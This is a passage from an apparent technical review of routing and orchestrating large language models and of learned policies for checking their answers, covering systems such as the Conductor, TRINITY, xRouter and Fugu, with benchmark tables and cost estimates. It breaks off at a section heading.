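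That drop of 3.2 points probably understates how much worse ProbeDirichlet does on unfamiliar material. It had trained on maths problems, and one of the "unfamiliar" datasets, on which it scored 73.9, was also made up of maths problems. On humanities and social science questions it scored about 58. Like other routers that read internal activations, it also won't work with most commercial models. Four simple signals that need no training, such as asking the small model whether it can answer, averaged close to 50 everywhere, so their scores had little room to fall.

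A table of rules also has trouble with new kinds of request, but its default row can catch those that match no other row. A learned router usually scores an unfamiliar request like any other, so the operator has to add a separate test for unfamiliarity.

### Routers that keep choosing the same model

A router may stop matching models to requests, even when the requests are familiar. Lu and colleagues report that Lai and Ye (2026), in *When Routing Collapses*, showed that trained routers tend to settle on a small set of favoured models. Their detailed results appear to include extreme cases. On RouterBench, TagRouter scored exactly 80.27% with each of three embedding models, and IRT-Router got the same score with each of four. Most likely, both sent every request to the same model, probably the best one in the pool.

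If so, that single model was hard to beat. Nearest neighbours had the highest average on that benchmark, 80.39%, an advantage of about a tenth of a point. EquiRouter, Lai and Ye's own method, scored 80.36% and was among the five best overall, all of which had similar scores.

Collapse is sensible when one model is the best choice for nearly every request and price doesn't matter, though the operator then doesn't need a router. It is more harmful when the router was supposed to save money, because easy requests keep going to the expensive model. Average accuracy won't reveal this and may even look excellent, so the operator has to check the route log for how often each model was chosen and whether that changes with the type of request.

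### Whether the labels pay for themselves

Published savings figures usually leave out the cost of collecting graded answers. Li and colleagues spent $2,772 collecting and grading answers to 12,446 questions from the pool of flagship models, including about $500 for the models that judged the answers. Collecting answers from the small models also took 1,000 GPU hours.

On the flagship figures, it would take about 260,000 requests to recover $2,772. GPT-5 cost about 3.4 cents per test question, so saving 31.7% is worth about 1.1 cents per request. A service with a million requests a month would break even in eight days. A company with a thousand a day would need more than eight months, and by then it would probably want different models in the pool. Each new model adds the cost of running it on all the questions, which was $22 for Qwen3-235B, $416 for GPT-5 and $769 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding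 judging.

Those labels were cheap because the questions came with known answers or a judge model could grade the responses. If people had to spend one minute grading each of the 161,520 answers, at $30 an hour, the labels would cost about $81,000, and it would take over seven million requests to recover that. Few companies would grade so many answers by hand, but a smaller sample would give the router less to learn from.

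A domain table also needs graded answers, but fewer. Testing all 13 models on 100 questions from each of ten domains would take 8% as many questions and cost very roughly $220. That is enough to find large differences, such as Claude's lead over GPT-5 on software bugs, but not to settle differences of two or three points. A nearest-neighbour router could use the same answers, so a team could build both and compare them before paying for more answers.

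### A fair test

Existing studies each answer part of the question, under different conditions. RouterArena, a 2025 benchmark with 8,400 questions, compares complete routing systems that each use their own models. According to Li and colleagues, its published data don't include each model's result on each question. The comparison may help a customer choose a product, but it can't show whether a high score comes from a good router or good models. Wu and colleagues make a similar complaint about overall accuracy, since a strong large model can hide a router's poor choices.

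A convincing test would give every policy the same pool of models. One policy should be a carefully built domain table, with models chosen on the training questions and domains based only on information the application has. If a classifier has to infer the domain, its mistakes should count against the table. The test should also include the best single model and a nearest-neighbour router. Requests should come from real traffic, with the test requests later than the training ones, so that some distribution shift occurs naturally. The test should also add a new model to the pool halfway through, because trained routers and tables need updating when that happens.

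A comparison should then count the models' answers, the graded examples, the router's computation and the hours people spend on updates. None of the studies here counted all of these. The closest to a direct comparison is between tables and routers in two pools of small models, where the table led by 1.2 points with the help of hindsight and the router led by 2.0 points without it. Differences that small could easily reverse once the graded examples and updates are counted.

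## Do learned compositions beat fixed workflows on multi-step tasks?

A composition can in principle score higher than the oracle, because one model may repair another's mistake, whereas a router only passes on one model's answer. Learning might therefore achieve more here than in choosing a single model, where many methods scored nearly the same. Orchestrators that learned to arrange their own compositions have beaten each individual model in their pools and the fixed workflows their developers compared them with. But most of the lead over individual models disappears when those models may reason at full length, and the fixed workflows were weaker than what a competent team would build.

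### How an orchestrator learns to write plans

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, describe an orchestrator they trained at Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo. The Conductor is a language model with 7 billion parameters. It directs seven workers: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open-model set-ups. Training repeats these steps:

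1. The Conductor reads a question and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker, gives it an instruction in plain English, and lists which earlier answers it may see.
2. Software carries out the plan, and the last worker's answer becomes the final answer.
3. The plan earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, 0.5 if it is wrong, and 0 if the software can't read the plan.
4. The Conductor writes 64 plans for the same question. An update then makes the plans with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

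In one example, the question is a programming problem about lists of numbers. The Conductor prompts worker 2 to devise an algorithm, then gives worker 0 that answer and prompts it to write the algorithm in Python.

The size of each update depends on the plan's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 16 of the 64 plans lead to the right answer and the other 48 to a wrong one. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each successful plan has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed plan about −0.58. If all 64 succeed, every advantage is zero, so the Conductor learns nothing from that question.

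The whole plan receives a single reward, so if the second of three steps was useless but the answer came out right, the training update encourages that step along with the others. The reward also doesn't include cost, but the trained Conductor still used only about three steps on average, fewer on factual questions and more on hard programming problems.

The training run took 200 rounds of four questions each and produced 51,200 plans, or 64 for each question. In later tests a plan cost about 2.4 cents. At that price, the workers' answers during training would have cost roughly $1,200, less than half of what Li and colleagues spent on graded answers for their flagship routers.

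The Conductor's workers are identified only by number, so it has to learn their strengths from results rather than rely on their reputations. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains an orchestrator by reward and hides the workers' names, but it gives the orchestrator their rankings by capability and cost.

### Evolving a much smaller coordinator

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the same seven workers with a coordinator that writes no instructions. At each turn, a model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the question and everything the workers have written, and condenses them into 1,024 numbers. A single layer of 10,240 weights turns these into ten scores, one for each of the seven workers and one for each of the three roles they can play. A *thinker* plans or criticises, a *worker* carries out part of the task, and a *verifier* accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. The process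 stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

Training on labelled examples would have been impractical. Labels for a single choice of model took about 147,000 model calls, and Xu and colleagues estimate that labels for every sequence of five choices and roles would take about 87 billion. So they used an evolutionary method, which requires only a check of whether the final answer was right. In each round, software makes about 32 slightly altered copies of the coordinator, runs each one 16 times, and averages them into a new coordinator, giving more weight to the more successful copies.

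REINFORCE, a basic gradient method, averaged 37% on the four main benchmarks with a comparable budget, while evolution averaged 70%. Its updates were mostly noise because the reward was yes-or-no and each of the thousands of weights had a tiny influence. This doesn't show that training by reward fails in general, because the Conductor's training also uses gradients.

The paper's most useful comparison is between TRINITY and a one-step router. Xu and colleagues trained the same layer of weights on graded answers to pick one model per question, and this router averaged 66.1%. TRINITY averaged 70.4%, but unlike the router, it also adjusted some of the small model's internals. Without that adjustment TRINITY averaged 67.9%, so using several turns and roles added only about 1.8 points over picking one model once. The true gap may be larger because the router may have trained on questions it was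 later tested on. Its labels cover 175 programming questions, exactly the number in the test set.

TRINITY's lead was very small on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. It scored 50.0% on AIME, a 30-question maths contest, while the best single models scored 46.7%, a lead of one question. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on BigCodeBench, which tests code that calls many software libraries.

Xu and colleagues also disclose in an appendix that they chose their benchmarks and workers together, by searching for the combination in which sending each benchmark to its best model would reduce errors most, compared with the best single model. This is a reasonable way to study coordination, but it creates a selection effect, because the setting was picked as one where coordination should help. An operator's own tasks and models may not be like that. The Conductor's main tests use the same four benchmarks and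 workers.

### When the workers may think for longer

In one set of tests, Nielsen and colleagues limited every worker to 4,096 tokens per answer and its lowest reasoning setting. In another, they removed both limits. These averages over seven benchmarks are calculated from their published scores:

| Policy | Limited workers (%) | Full reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 59.1 | 74.8 |
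| Best model for each benchmark, in hindsight | 61.7 | 75.8 |
| Conductor | 67.9 | 77.3 |

When the workers' reasoning is limited, the Conductor leads the best single model by 8.8 points. With full reasoning, it leads that model by 2.5 points and a table that assigns one model to each benchmark by 1.4. The change is clearest on AIME, where the lead shrinks from 20 points to 2.5, less than one question. The Conductor's advantage in the limited tests therefore probably came largely from extra thinking time, which the workers could have used without it.

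Both teams tried to make the budgets fair by letting the single models write five times as many tokens, but this only works if the models use the extra tokens. Both teams left the reasoning setting at its lowest, and GPT-5 wrote little more than before. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, its answers grew from 1,113 tokens to 1,207 and its score rose from 57.5% to 58.4%. With full reasoning, it scores 82.9%. Gemini's answers more than doubled in length, and its score rose by almost 13 points.

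On LiveCodeBench, the Conductor scored 64.3% with limited workers, far below GPT-5 on its own with full reasoning. The tests with limited workers therefore don't show that a chain of short answers can replace a long one.

A plan also costs more than a single call. On MMLU, a set of questions on academic subjects, Nielsen and colleagues find that the Conductor costs 0.9 cents per question, less than models that answer five times and take a vote. A single answer from Gemini should cost about a fifth of its five-vote price, or 0.33 cents. By that estimate, the Conductor costs 2.7 times as much as one Gemini call and raises accuracy from 91.5% to 93.1%. An operator might well pay that for legal questions but not for general chat.

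### Whether the tasks need several models

A composition can help by dividing the work into steps or by mixing models. To separate these effects, Nielsen and colleagues replaced every worker in the Conductor's plans with GPT-5. On three benchmarks that the Conductor hadn't trained on, with full reasoning, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6%, the all-GPT-5 plans 69.8% and the normal Conductor 72.9%. Dividing the work therefore added 1.2 points and mixing models another 3.1.

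Much of the benefit of mixing models doesn't require a plan, though. Using the best single model for each of these three benchmarks would have given an average of 71.0%. GPT-5 was the best single model only on AIME, where the all-GPT-5 plans did as well as the normal Conductor.

TRINITY's internals suggest the same thing. From the coordinator's 1,024 numbers, a simple classifier identified which of the four benchmarks a question came from with no errors, but it correctly predicted which worker the coordinator would choose only 71% of the time. The coordinator clearly has enough information to choose a model by task type, but it is less clear how much more it does.

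Some results suggest that learned routing can make finer choices. On LiveCodeBench, the Conductor learned to have Gemini and Claude plan the solution and GPT-5 write the final code, which worked far better than having GPT-5 plan. On some BigCodeBench questions, GPT-5 broke the strict formatting rules when it did the final check, and handing that step to a much smaller open model fixed the problem. Few people would have guessed that, and a table that assigns one model to each task type couldn't express it.

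### Which fixed workflows lost

The main fixed workflow in both papers is *Mixture of Agents*, in which all seven workers answer the question and an eighth call merges their answers. With limited workers, it averaged 62.1% on the four main benchmarks, lower than both the Conductor (72.4%) and Gemini alone (64.1%).

The set-up explains much of that. The model that merged the answers was picked at random, so it could be Gemma 3, an open model that solved only 7% of the LiveCodeBench problems on its own. Nielsen and colleagues found in the logs that wrong answers from weak models often misled the merging model. A competent team would have dropped the weakest models and used GPT-5 or Gemini to merge the answers. The researchers used each method's default settings, which is common practice, but it means they compared a trained orchestrator with an untuned workflow.

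MASRouter also lost, averaging 56.9%. It is a learned router that picks models and roles for workflows designed by people, so its loss is evidence against one kind of learning as much as against fixed designs. Nielsen and colleagues write that every rival except the one-step router RouterDC cost more to run than the Conductor, but their cost table lists MASRouter at 1.3 cents per question and the Conductor at 2.4. MASRouter cost less because its tokens were cheaper, although it used more of them.

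The Conductor was not compared with an obvious baseline, its own most common plan. If it usually has Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the code, an engineer could use that arrangement as a fixed workflow for programming problems, with a shorter one for factual questions. Comparing the Conductor with these fixed workflows would show how much it gains by writing a new plan for every question. OneFlow's fixed workflows also came from an automatic search, and a single cheap model did much better with them than when it answered directly, so a fixed workflow need not perform much worse than a new plan for each question.

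The evidence for TRINITY has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues didn't test a fixed order of thinker, worker and verifier with a well-chosen model in each role, which is the first thing most engineers would try. They did remove the roles, then the choice of models, and the average score fell by 3 to 9 points, depending on what they removed and which model remained.

### A trained planner and an untrained one

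A team that wants plans written on the spot could also ask a strong model to write them, without any training. Nielsen and colleagues tried this with the same prompt that the Conductor uses. They gave the untrained planners twice the output limit and let them retry whenever their plans were unreadable. With full reasoning, the results were:

| Planner | LiveCodeBench | AIME | BigCodeBench | GPQA | Average |
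|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-5 alone) | 82.9 | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5, all seven workers | 50.9 | 76.7 | 34.5 | 77.8 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5, three strongest workers | 67.4 | 93.3 | 33.1 | 86.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three strongest workers | 70.3 | 93.3 | 35.1 | 87.6 | 71.6 |
| Trained Conductor, all seven workers | 83.9 | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 | 75.6 |

Training clearly helped, but more than 80% of the Conductor's lead over Gemini comes from LiveCodeBench, and the Conductor had trained on older problems from that benchmark. On AIME and GPQA, which were new to both, Gemini did as well without training.

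The untrained planners made mistakes because they relied on prior assumptions about the other models. For instance, they didn't account for Claude's weakness at contest problems, and they assigned the final check to small open models. Removing the four weak workers by hand raised GPT-5's average by ten points, more than the trained Conductor's lead over either of the restricted planners. Restricting the pool by hand can therefore achieve some of the same improvement as training.

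Even the restricted planners averaged slightly less than GPT-5 with no plan at all, so adding an orchestrator may lower performance. Xu and colleagues also tried Gemini as an untrained coordinator over all seven workers. They report its average as 64.1% in the text and 53.8% in a table, and the individual scores support the lower figure. TRINITY scored higher than either figure.

The trained Conductor also relied on human input, since its prompt contains four examples of successful plans that the researchers selected to show a range of lengths and workers. A version trained without these examples averaged 67.8% on the four main benchmarks with limited workers, 4.6 points below the full version. Replacing the instructions the Conductor writes with a standard request to solve the question lowered the score by 1.9 points. The examples therefore mattered more than the Conductor's skill at writing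 instructions, at least on these tasks.

### Where complex plans failed to appear

A team at the software company Salesforce had much less luck with compositions. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, started from the same family of 7-billion-parameter models as the Conductor. Their router can answer a question itself, or call one or more models from a pool of 12 and then write its own answer or pass one of theirs on. The reward is

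R = success × (K − λC)

where success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus, C is the total cost of the calls and λ is the weight on cost. A wrong answer earns nothing however cheap it was, and among right answers the cheaper ones earn more.

The router settled into reading the question, picking a model and formatting the response. Qian and colleagues had hoped it would instead learn to switch models when an intermediate result looked bad, or have several models refine an answer in turn. They think reward training explores too little to find complicated strategies when simple ones already work reasonably well.

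Qian and colleagues' settings may have contributed. To control cost and delay, they disabled simultaneous calls to several models and long chains of calls, which ruled out some of the strategies they hoped to see. Each extra call also lowered the reward unless it turned a wrong answer into a right one. The Conductor had no cost penalty and was given examples of multi-step plans before it started. Qian and colleagues suggest giving the router such examples in future. The Conductor scored 4.6 points lower without them, which supports the idea.

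Other things went wrong too:

- The newer Qwen3-4B resisted training, because it kept reasoning on its own instead of calling other models. Qwen2.5-3B also failed, and only the 7B version of Qwen2.5 learned the task well.
- A higher weight on cost didn't always lower the cost, and spending more didn't always improve the answers.
- Adding five models to the pool kept accuracy stable or raised it, but the router also began to choose more expensive models. The researchers now suspect that a small pool from one family of models may work better.

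The trained router cost less than GPT-5 in the same role. On a set of olympiad problems, it scored 83% at 0.32 cents per question, while GPT-5 scored 84% at 2.9 cents. But GPT-5-nano, a small model not trained to route, scored 82% at 0.18 cents. Across all eight benchmarks, the trained router averaged 72.6%, and GPT-5-nano averaged 71.1% at a little over half the router's cost. The GPT models mostly answered questions themselves when asked to route, so comparing the router with GPT-5-nano is close to comparing a learned composition with one cheap model.

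Qian and colleagues write that combining models helps, but less than they had expected. For many applications, they add, a single capable model may be the better investment once a team accounts for the engineering and monitoring.

### Fugu, the product

Most of these benchmarks consist of self-contained questions, which become multi-step tasks only because the orchestrator divides them up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that TRINITY can plan to use tools but can't use them. Fugu, Sakana AI's commercial successor to TRINITY, is meant for longer work such as repairing software. The company's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. The basic version builds on TRINITY but drops the roles and picks a single worker for each input, which makes it a learned router in the sense used here. Fugu Ultra composes workflows of several agents and takes longer.

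The basic version trains in two stages. First, Sakana AI runs every worker several times on questions with known answers and turns each worker's average score into a target share. The formula is

share of worker j = e^(score of j / τ) / sum of e^(score / τ) over all workers

where τ controls how strongly the shares favour the best worker. If three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and τ is 0.1, the shares are about 73%, 27% and 0.1%. The router thus learns that the second worker is nearly as good as the first, which a label naming only the winner would hide.

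The second stage trains the router by evolution on whole tasks from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The router picks a worker at every turn, and the reward depends on whether the task gets done. Sakana AI found that some models plan well but are unreliable at editing files or reacting to error messages, and scores on single questions don't reveal this.

All of Fugu's benchmark scores are the company's own. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, which announced the test version in April 2026, compares it with three models:

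| Benchmark | Best single model | Fugu Mini | Fugu Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.4 (Gemini 3.1) | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest problems) | 92.4 (Opus 4.6) | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 53.4 (Opus 4.6) | 51.3 | 54.2 |

Fugu Ultra leads by 0.7 or 0.8 points on each, which is one or two of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond. Fugu Mini, the faster version, scores below the best single model every time. The comparison on SWE-bench Pro is also uneven, because Anthropic produced the Opus figure itself, using different software around the model.

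The version released in June scored higher. According to ETV Bharat's *Japanese AI Startup's Fugu Matches Anthropic's Fable & Mythos But Sparks Debate* (2026), Fugu Ultra reached 93.2 on LiveCodeBench and the basic version 92.9, while both scored 95.5 on GPQA Diamond. If those figures hold up, composing a workflow was almost no better than picking one good worker on these two benchmarks. The benchmarks may now be too easy to show a difference, and Fugu Ultra should do better on longer tasks.

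The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports mixed experiences from early users on longer tasks. Ethan Mollick, a researcher who tests new models, called Fugu Ultra "incredibly slow" after his usual coding tests took 30 minutes. In another user's test, it built a small game in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the user liked Fugu's game less. Several people praised its code reviews. These are anecdotes, but they come from people who don't work for Sakana AI.

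In July, Sakana AI claimed gains of up to 7.9 points for version 1.1 of Fugu Ultra. Nobody had independently verified them at the time, according to The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable*. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) followed in September, with Fugu Max aimed at low cost and a larger pool of open models.

The Decoder reports that Sakana AI needs about two weeks of training and evaluation to add a new top model to Fugu's pool. Sakana does this work for Fugu's customers, but a team that trains its own orchestrator would have to repeat it for every important release.

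### Choosing among ready-made workflows

A less ambitious use of learning is to keep a few fixed methods and learn which one suits each task. *Select-then-Solve*, from April 2026, reports 53.1% for a learned selector and 50.3% for the best fixed method. This 2.8-point gain is about as large as the gains of good one-shot routers over the best single model.

*Learning Compositional Meta-Routing*, from August 2026, shows that an average can hide unnecessary steps and sensitivity to changed conditions. Its learned policy matched the oracle on answers but made 28 unnecessary retrievals, and it lost 24.1 points when the researchers reworded the tasks. The fixed workflows coped with the rewording but failed when components went down.

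Of these two weaknesses, outages are easier to handle, because an outage produces an error message and an engineer can write a rule that switches to another component when one appears. A reworded request makes the learned policy take a worse route without producing an error, so the operator finds out only by checking the answers or by testing the policy on reworded requests before release.

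## Can a learned policy decide how much to check?

Checking every answer equally wastes effort on answers that were already right, and it can spoil some of them. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, by having it answer the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and then check each answer. Checking multiplied token use by 2.5 but left accuracy at 93.4%, because the model spoiled as many right answers as it corrected wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

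A learned policy could decide how much to check each answer. Recent tests suggest that this saves effort when the right answers are known in advance. It is less clear whether such a policy would detect a new kind of fault.

### Three levels of checking for financial questions

Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, trained a router that picks a level of checking after a model has answered a question about a company's financial report. There are three levels:

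- no check
- a light check, which corrects only obvious slips such as a wrongly copied value
- a full check, in which the model solves the question again without seeing its first answer, a calculator does the arithmetic, and the system compares the two results

To train the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three levels on 6,251 questions from a dataset called FinQA. They labelled each question with the level that had the highest value of

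correctness − λ × token cost

where correctness is 1 or 0. Suppose the costs are 1 unit without a check, 2 with a light one and 5 with a full one, and λ is 0.05. If the checks never spoil a right answer, the values are:

| First answer | No check | Light check | Full check | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | No check |
| Wrong, and a light check repairs it | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Light check |
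| Wrong, and only a full check repairs it | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.75 | Full check |
| Wrong, and neither check repairs it | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.25 | No check |

The last row shows that the router learns not to check wrong answers that its checks can't repair. That makes sense if the aim is to raise accuracy per dollar, but not if the operator wants to find out where the system fails.

In use, the router uses only simple features of the question, the report and the first answer, such as whether the question asks for a percentage and the answer isn't one. Jenq and Shen tested it on 1,147 new questions with six models, three from the GPT-5.4 family and three from the Qwen family. For all six, the routers were more accurate than the fixed levels of checking for the same number of tokens. They were often nearly as accurate as running full checks on every question, and in some settings as accurate or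 more so.

The paper presents these results as curves without a table of accuracies, so the savings are hard to compare with those of other methods. Each curve shows the best of 104 routers (four kinds of classifier at 26 values of λ), chosen by their test results, which slightly overstates the method's performance. The paper compares the routers only with the three fixed levels. A competent team would probably try a hand-written rule first, such as running a full check whenever the answer is in the wrong unit. The decision tree, whose learned rules look most like hand-written ones, did worst of the four classifiers, which is some evidence that a few thresholds aren't enough here.

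### Searching until an answer passes

A system can also use the results of earlier checks to decide how much more checking to do. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) considers systems that draft many answers, score each one with little effort and run a more demanding check on the most promising. For a programming problem, the more demanding check might run a full set of hidden tests.

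A fixed policy drafts and tests the same number of programs for every problem. The paper's method, ADAP, works in rounds that get larger. If a test costs ten times as much as a draft, the first round drafts 8 programs and tests up to 6 of them, starting with the highest-scoring. If none passes, the second round drafts 32 more and tests up to 12, and the third drafts 64 and tests up to 24. The search ends as soon as a program passes.

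The test used 27 maths contest problems and 83 programming problems. The cheapest fixed policy that always succeeded cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on the maths problems and 5.5 times as much on the programming problems. At the same average cost as ADAP, the best fixed policy succeeded in only 74.4% of maths trials and 88.0% of programming trials.

ADAP's expected cost is provably at most 154 times that of an ideal policy that knows how the scores are distributed and how well they predict success. The proof assumes that a higher-scoring answer is never less likely to pass. The bound is very loose, since in the tests ADAP's cost was only three to four times that of the cheapest budgets chosen in hindsight.

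People wrote ADAP's schedule, and it adapts only to the problem at hand, so it isn't a learned policy in the sense used here. Dughmi and colleagues designed it this way because a predictor of difficulty trained on past requests can fail when new requests differ from those it was trained on. They compared ADAP with an idealised predictor that sorted problems into five groups by their true success rates. The predictor cost 13% less than ADAP in maths and 7% more in programming. The study is good evidence for varying the amount of checking, but not for learning how much to check from past requests.

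The evaluation of ADAP also covers only problems that the model could solve. It excludes 33 of the 60 maths problems because none of the 512 drafts for each was right. ADAP would keep searching on such problems, so an operator would have to limit the search. The verifier was also nearly ideal, because it used known answers in maths and the full set of hidden tests in programming.

### Choosing which steps to check

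In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) varies the amount of checking within a single solution. At each step of a maths problem, a model proposes several ways to continue. Fixed rules discard proposals that use undefined symbols or contradict earlier steps. A learned score then ranks the rest, and a formula sets how many of the best go to the verifier.

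The abstract claims 44% fewer verifier calls, but the results in the paper show 44.8 calls per problem against 64 for the methods it competes with, which is 30% fewer. Accuracy was 55.2%, against 51.8% for beam search, a standard method that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at every step. Qu also added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Set-up | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy (%) |
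|---|---|---|
| Check every proposal | 64.0 | 45.0 |
| Add the fixed rules | 58.0 | 47.6 |
| Add a ranking by distance to the goal | 54.0 | 51.8 |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2 |

The fixed rules account for almost a third of the saving in calls. Qu credits the last improvement to varying the number of checks, but the full method also adds a second trained score to the ranking, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The formula is also debatable because it treats a wide spread of scores as a sign of uncertainty, when it could also mean that one proposal is clearly the best. All of these results come from a model with only 1 billion parameters, and a stronger one would make fewer of the malformed proposals that the rules remove.

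### A second look or a longer first attempt

Money spent on a second, checking call could instead pay for a longer first attempt. Dip and colleagues tested this directly. They limited the first attempt to 4,096 tokens and trained a gate, a small classifier that predicts whether a check will repair the answer. If the gate says yes, the same model tests its answer in at least two ways, for example by substituting it back into the problem. The rival policy makes no checks and allows the first attempt 8,192 tokens. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems:

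| Policy | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempt, no check | 59.0 | 4,313 | 93.4 | 1,180 |
| Short attempt, always check | 75.5 | 8,125 | 93.4 | 2,932 |
| Short attempt, learned gate | 76.3 | 7,104 | 94.5 | 1,335 |
| Longer attempt, no check | 76.0 | 5,124 | 94.5 | 1,157 |

The gate beats checking everything, but the longer attempt matches the gate's accuracy within the margin of error and uses 28% fewer tokens on MATH500. On GSM8K, the longer limit used slightly fewer tokens than the short one, because fewer attempts were cut off and needed an extra call to extract an answer.

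The reason is that 45% of the short attempts on MATH500 ran out of tokens. Only 12% of those were right, compared with 98% of the attempts that finished. The gate had mostly learned to spot unfinished work, which software can detect without training. Based on a calculation from the published results for finished and unfinished attempts, a rule that checked only the unfinished ones would have scored 75.7% on MATH500, 0.6 points less than the gate, and the same as the gate on GSM8K. Not every simple rule does as well, since another heuristic tested in the paper checked 64% of the MATH500 answers and scored 74.9%.

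Dip and colleagues recommend setting the length of the first attempt before adding any checks. They think selective checks can be useful when a company needs explicit verification or wants fewer right answers changed. Checking every answer on MATH500 changed 2.2% of them from right to wrong, and the gate reduced that to 1.0%. The study used one small model, but the other studies of learned checking should also have compared checking with a longer attempt.

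### Learning when to stop

For a system of several agents, deciding how much to check is part of deciding when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 works up to 4 May 2026 and found no explicit method that used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to decide when to stop. The systems stopped on an outside signal or after a fixed number of steps. Zhang selected the works by hand and doesn't claim to cover the whole field.

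*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) has since described such a method. Its orchestrator can either call a worker, which may be a verifier, or stop. Each call incurs a penalty of λ times its cost, and stopping earns a score for the result. The orchestrator therefore learns to make another call only if that call is likely to raise the score by more than the penalty.

Adding a checker wastes money unless a later worker reads its report, and letting a later worker read reports achieves nothing without a checker. Training that judges each change separately may reject both, even though together they would help. Liu and Xiong's method therefore also estimates the effects of pairs of decisions. Removing these pair estimates lowered accuracy by 7 to 17 points on two programming benchmarks. The main results measure the whole orchestrator, so they don't show how much it gained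 from learning to stop.

Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, train a separate controller to decide when to stop. They first run every agent to completion on the training questions and calculate how much better or worse the reward would have been if the system had stopped at each point. The controller learns to predict that difference from the question, the share of agents that have finished and the share of their answers that agree. On GSM8K, the system was about as accurate as MaAS, an earlier learned orchestrator, but took 11.7 seconds per question instead of 48.1. Part of the speedup came from faster plans rather than early stopping.

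### When agreement misleads

Agents can agree because they all relied on the same false document, so agreement is not always a good reason to stop checking. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates how this affects the value of a check, using synthetic votes and no language models.

Nine workers vote yes or no. In ordinary cases, each has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. In 10% of cases, a shared failure misleads them, and each is wrong with a probability of 80% in one version and 90% in another. A verifier, which is wrong 2% of the time, can replace the majority's verdict with its own. For votes with a given margin,

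value of a check = majority's error rate − verifier's error rate

Krishnamaneni and Kurni's formula gives these error rates for the majority:

| Vote | Share of cases, 80% version | Majority wrong | Share of cases, 90% version | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 8.3% | 26.0% | 7.5% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 17.9% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 30.2% | 10.1% | 28.9% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 30.2% | 10.0% | 31.1% | 12.5% |
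| 9–0 | 13.4% | 10.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

In the 80% version, a close vote is the best reason to check. But in the 90% version, unanimous verdicts are wrong 24.28% of the time, more often than 5–4 votes. Of every 1,000 cases in that version, 100 involve a shared failure, and all nine workers are wrong together in about 39 of them. In the 900 ordinary cases, all nine are right together only about 121 times, so about 39 of 160 unanimous verdicts are wrong.

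Krishnamaneni and Kurni then compare ways to spend a fixed number of checks, enough to cover every 5–4 and 6–3 vote, or about a quarter of all cases. The remaining error rates are:

| Policy | 80% version | 90% version |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Check close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Check at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Check where the expected gain is highest | 7.93% | 6.73% |

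Most people writing a rule by hand would check the close votes, but in the 90% version that does worse than checking cases at random. The best policy there checks unanimous verdicts first and 5–4 votes next. A policy fitted to graded cases could find that order, which favours learning, but only if the graded cases cover every margin. The vote counts alone barely distinguish the two versions, since unanimous votes make up 13% of cases in one and 16% in the other. A team that had graded only close votes would have no evidence that its unanimous verdicts were the bigger problem.

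The verifier may also make the same mistake as the workers. If it is always wrong during a shared failure in the 80% version, checking every case leaves 11.80% error, slightly more than with no checks. Dip and colleagues found real cases in which their model's check repeated the faulty reasoning of its first attempt.

A verifier from a different model family should reduce the risk. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much accuracy improves if a model keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by other families, and the gain shrank as the solver's and verifier's answers became more alike. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. BudgetVerify and the gate of Dip and colleagues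 both use the same model to answer and check, so a different checker might have improved their results.

### Faults that nobody is looking for

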